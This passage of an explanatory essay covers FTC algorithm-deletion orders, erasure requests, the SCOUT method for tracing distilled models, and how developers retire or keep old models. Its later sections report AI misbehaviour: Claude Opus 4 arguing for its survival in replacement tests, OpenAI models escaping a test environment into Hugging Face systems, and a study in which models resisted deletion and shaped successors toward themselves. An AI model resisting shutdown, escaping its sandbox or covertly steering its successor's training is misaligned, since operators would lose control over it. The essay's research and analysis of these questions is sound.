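The American law firm Mintz (2024) traces algorithm deletion orders to the Cambridge Analytica case. The company had illegally collected data from Facebook users, and the FTC ordered it to delete "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion for deceiving users about privacy controls, but neither had to give up the algorithms it had built. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra therefore called the 2021 settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo app Ever, an "important course correction".

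The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, used nearly the same wording for Kurbo, a program that tracked children's food and weight. The law firm Wiley quotes the wording in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to broader terms over its use of facial recognition, and a court approved them two months later in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

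| Company | Models it had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users | 90 days |
| WW | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Personal Information" from children using Kurbo | 90 days |
| Rite Aid | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos | 45 days |

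None of these definitions mentions distillation. Suppose Everalbum had used its face-recognition model to label a million licensed photographs of other people, trained a student on the labels, and then deleted the first model. The student's training data would include no photos from Ever. On a narrow reading, Everalbum could keep the student because its developers used the labels, not the Ever photos. On a broad reading, they used the Ever photos "in part", because the labels depend on what the first model learned from them, and Everalbum would have to delete the student too. The words "in part" give the broad reading some support, but the FTC may have chosen them only to cover models trained on a mixture of proper and improper data.

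Rite Aid's order fits the broad reading better because it covers data as well as models. Labels from a model trained on customers' images are arguably data derived in part from those images, and a student model trained on the labels would then be derived from the images too. If the student's answers reached the web and another company trained a model on them, that model would also derive in some small part from the images. A court would presumably stop well before that point, but the order sets no limit.

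The orders also bind only certain people. Everalbum's applies to the company, its successors, its staff and anyone working with them who knows about the order. An unrelated developer who had already trained a student on the model's outputs could keep that student. Rite Aid's order went further. Within 60 days, the company had to identify every third party, apart from governments, that had received the images or anything derived from them, tell each one to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. This reaches models only one step beyond the company, because recipients don't have to trace anyone they supplied in turn. If a recipient refuses to delete the material, Rite Aid's only further duty is to send the reply to the FTC.

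An order of this kind would probably not apply to the bank's loan screener, because the bank collected its loan records lawfully and the problem is a rule in the decisions. Rite Aid's order is unusual because it also covers how a system behaves. It bans facial recognition in the company's shops for five years and sets conditions for any other biometric surveillance system the company uses on its customers. Rite Aid must test such a system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and must measure whether errors vary with characteristics such as race, sex and age. If Rite Aid has reason to believe that the system contributes to discrimination and can't fix the problem quickly, it must stop using the system. It must also review where the system's training data came from.

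This testing requirement may be more useful against hidden decision rules than the deletion requirement. A test of the replacement can find a bad rule whether the replacement copied it from the old system, learned it from the same records or got it from somewhere else. But the testers have to compare the right groups, because a comparison by race and sex might miss a penalty on one postcode.

### A retreat from deletion, and a voluntary case

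The FTC may now be giving up deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, list General Motors and Amazon among the companies that earlier accepted it. But in March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion.

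In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. According to the FTC, Clarifai asked for them because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company deleted the data. The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on the data.

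That was about 12 years after Clarifai received the photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai said it had not shared the data with third parties but did not say how long it had used the models. Nobody outside the company knows whether anything derived from the models survives elsewhere. If Clarifai ever used one of them to label images for a later model, its statement does not make clear whether it counted the later model as "trained on" the photos.

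### Erasure requests usually leave the model alone

Companies respond differently when one person asks them to erase personal data. According to *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, by Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, the company deletes the person's data wherever it is stored and leaves it out of all future training, but keeps the models that have already learned from it. Kota argues that one person's influence is spread so thinly across billions of weights that retraining would hardly improve that person's privacy. The argument applies only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model hasn't memorised the data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota says, the company should consider retraining the model at its next planned update.

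Kota also argues that a company can guarantee and audit the exclusion of a record from future training, but that unlearning is not yet reliable enough for legal compliance. The relearning attacks on unlearned models support his point about unlearning. But no regulator has yet tested the exclusion of records in an enforcement case, and Kota's employer is one of the companies that would have to pay for a stricter rule.

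Erasing one person's data does almost nothing to remove a hidden decision rule. If the bank's log contains 250 applications from the penalised postcode and one applicant asks for erasure, 249 examples remain. Even if the bank erased all 250, the old screener would still decline those applicants' neighbours. A new screener trained on the old one's decisions about other people can also learn indirectly from the erased records, even if the bank keeps them all out of its training data.

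### Finding a model's descendants

An order that covered a model's descendants would work only if someone could find them, and good records would be the easiest way to do so. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, has a section where developers state whether they trained on data that AI models generated for them, and which models on the market generated it. A developer who answered honestly would name any outside teacher used this way, but might not name models whose text entered the training data by accident, such as the OpenAI models whose answers appeared on web pages that DeepSeek used for pretraining.

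If the records are missing or false, an auditor can still look for traces of a teacher in a model's writing. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method for this called SCOUT. It needs only text, and it works as follows:

1. Put the same prompts (200 in most of the experiments) to the suspect model and to every candidate teacher.
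2. Replace each word in the answers with its part of speech, and count every run of three, four or five. "The old bank closed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. This removes most of the subject matter and keeps the grammar.
3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, ignoring the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. Measure how far each of the suspect's answers is from each profile, and compare this with how far the other candidates' answers are from it.

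The score for a suspect *S* and a candidate teacher *T* is

*Z*(*S*, *T*) = average of [*δ<sub>i</sub>*(*S*, *T*) − *μ<sub>i</sub>*(*T*)] / *σ*(*T*)

Here *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the distance between the suspect's answer to prompt *i* and the candidate's profile, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average distance for the other candidates on the same prompt, and *σ* is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher. Suppose a suspect is 0.30 from Teacher A and 0.28 from Teacher B. The other candidates are typically 0.40 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.30 from B, with a spread of 0.04. The scores are then −2.0 for A and −0.5 for B. The suspect is slightly closer to B, but so are the other candidates, so A is the more likely teacher. If the gap between the two lowest scores (1.5 here) is below a threshold, the method does not identify a teacher.

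Jang and colleagues tried SCOUT on two families of models descended from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained two small Qwen models on R1's answers, and other groups had trained these further to produce 12 public models. Ten of the 12 had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing any more of R1's answers. SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all 12 models with prompts from each of four collections, two of mathematics and two of ordinary conversation. It also picked R1 for the two models DeepSeek had trained, but not for the original Qwen models. With only five prompts, it was right for an average of 10.7 of the 12 models on one mathematics collection and 11.7 on one conversation collection.

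An older method, DistillDetect, compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. On mathematics, it also identified R1 for all 12 suspects when given the version from before distillation, but for only 3 when given the version from just after. On the two conversation collections, it was correct for 0 and 4 suspects even with the pre-distillation version. An outside auditor often can't get that version, or can't be sure which one it is.

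In this test, SCOUT had to choose from options that always included R1, so the result doesn't show how often it would pick the wrong teacher. Jang and colleagues measured that on small students tested immediately after distillation, 19 trained on mathematics and 19 on conversation. The last row of the table covers several decisions per student and uses a threshold that was set without any students of the teacher in question.

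| Result | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Named the true teacher when it was a candidate | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Named another model when the true teacher was not a candidate | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Correct decisions about an unfamiliar teacher | 58 of 76 | 69 of 76 |

Zero false accusations out of 19 is encouraging, though the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. The misses matter more for a deletion order, because every missed student stays in use. Accuracy also fell sharply when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher. In some experiments, further fine-tuning made the original teacher impossible to identify. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result doesn't prove that a developer never used a teacher's outputs, and that a positive one needs support from other evidence. They have not tested SCOUT against a developer who tries to disguise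 the source.

SCOUT can identify a student without showing what the student learned. If a model's answers share R1's grammar, the model probably trained on R1's text, but it may not have learned a particular decision rule from that text. The method might also miss students that acquired a preference from number sequences or a biased grader, since neither provides the teacher's sentences to imitate. It can't be used on face-recognition systems like those in the FTC cases, because they don't write prose.

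Deletion can also hinder this kind of search. SCOUT needs the teacher's answers to the same prompts, so once a company has destroyed the teacher, an auditor can compare new suspects only with saved answers. A company could record answers to 200 standard prompts before deleting a model, but under an order as broad as Rite Aid's, those answers might count as derived data that the company must also delete. Everalbum's order lets the company keep material if a government agency asks for it. The FTC could use such an exception to preserve a small sample of answers for tracing descendants, without preserving the model.

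### Developers that keep retired models

Developers routinely withdraw models without an order from a regulator. A forum post, *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, puts the median time in service of public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.5 years. Withdrawing a model this way doesn't require the company to delete anything. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it uses significantly inside the company from then on.

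Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons for preserving retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Anthropic also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it calls this reason the most speculative. The last reason is safety. In fictional tests where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, the model argued for its own survival, mostly by ethical means, but misbehaved when the test left it no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that models will react less badly if retirement is reversible.

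Preserving a model's weights keeps its whole policy, including any part nobody has discovered, but it also lets investigators run tests that deletion would prevent. Vo and colleagues' probe for the owl preference needed the original teachers, and SCOUT needs a teacher's answers. If someone discovers a strange habit in a Claude model five years from now, Anthropic will be able to check whether its predecessors had it too.

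Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about how the company develops and uses future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published a support page. The retiring model's outputs therefore influenced what the company did next, but openly, through staff who read the requests and decided how to respond.

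OpenAI has also kept the weights of a model it withdrew for misbehaviour. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. In a later post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes the weights as quarantined.

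Quarantine stops the model from acting and keeps it available to investigators, but other models may still have the same tendencies. OpenAI's July statement names GPT-5.6 Sol as another model involved, but doesn't mention the prototype's saved rollouts or any models that share its starting weights. Withdrawing ChatGPT's Nerdy personality did not keep the goblin habit out of GPT-5.5, so OpenAI would need to test related models for whatever the prototype had learned.

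### Models that help to train their successors

A model that is about to retire could also influence its successor by helping to design it. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how a model's description of itself affects the choices it makes in that position. They fine-tuned five open models to use "I" for one of five things: the model's weights, its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 questions and answers that defined what the model was and what would end it. They removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement from this material.

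These definitions changed how the models responded to proposals to retire them. Models that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. But they accepted being shut down and deleted 74% of the time when an identical copy elsewhere would take over the work, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. This gives some support to Anthropic's hope that keeping the weights will make retirement less of a problem. It wouldn't help with every model, though, since models that identified with their current process accepted shutdown only 11% of the time even when an identical copy would replace them.

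In one of the successor scenarios, the model had built a more capable successor and would retire once the successor entered service. It could train the successor as its own continuation, as an independent model that took orders from it, or as an independent model that followed the human operator. In another scenario, it prepared training data with equal shares of six kinds of example, each teaching a different self-conception. It could keep the shares equal or raise one kind to half. The table gives averages over the five models.

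| What "I" refers to | Made the successor its continuation | Made the successor follow the operator | Raised the share of its own self-conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 4% | 96% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| Current process | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 41% | 67% |

A successor can belong to the same family or have the same goal or preferences, but it can't have the same weights or be the same running process. This probably explains why only three of the five kinds of model often chose continuation. All five usually favoured their own self-conception in the training data. The original models also changed the shares 67% of the time, so interfering with the mixture was common before this training. The difference after training was in which kind of example the models favoured. When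 they raised a share, they picked their own kind 74–99% of the time, compared with the roughly 17% expected if they had picked one of the six at random.

Hao and Ho then tested whether the models would choose a successor that shared the thing they identified with, or one that only described itself in the same way. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences kept that thing in the successor at least 94% of the time. But the original models kept their own preferences 98% of the time in the same scenario, so the fine-tuning did not create this tendency.

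Hao and Ho write that the models reproduced themselves against the operator's instruction. That seems too strong for a multiple-choice question that offers continuation as one of the options. No model had access to a real training pipeline, and each version came from a single LoRA training run. The experiment shows that a few plain statements about what a model is can change its answers about a successor, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it were choosing the training data.

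If a model made such choices in practice, the methods for tracing descendants could miss them. In the training-data scenario, the model only changes the proportions of existing examples, so a filter that checks examples one by one would find nothing wrong. If other authors had written the examples, there would be no reason to expect SCOUT to find the old model's grammar in the successor. A deletion order that covered the old model's outputs might not apply, because the successor may not have trained on any of them. The operator could detect the influence by recording the proportions before and after the model changed them, and by training a small control successor on the original mixture.
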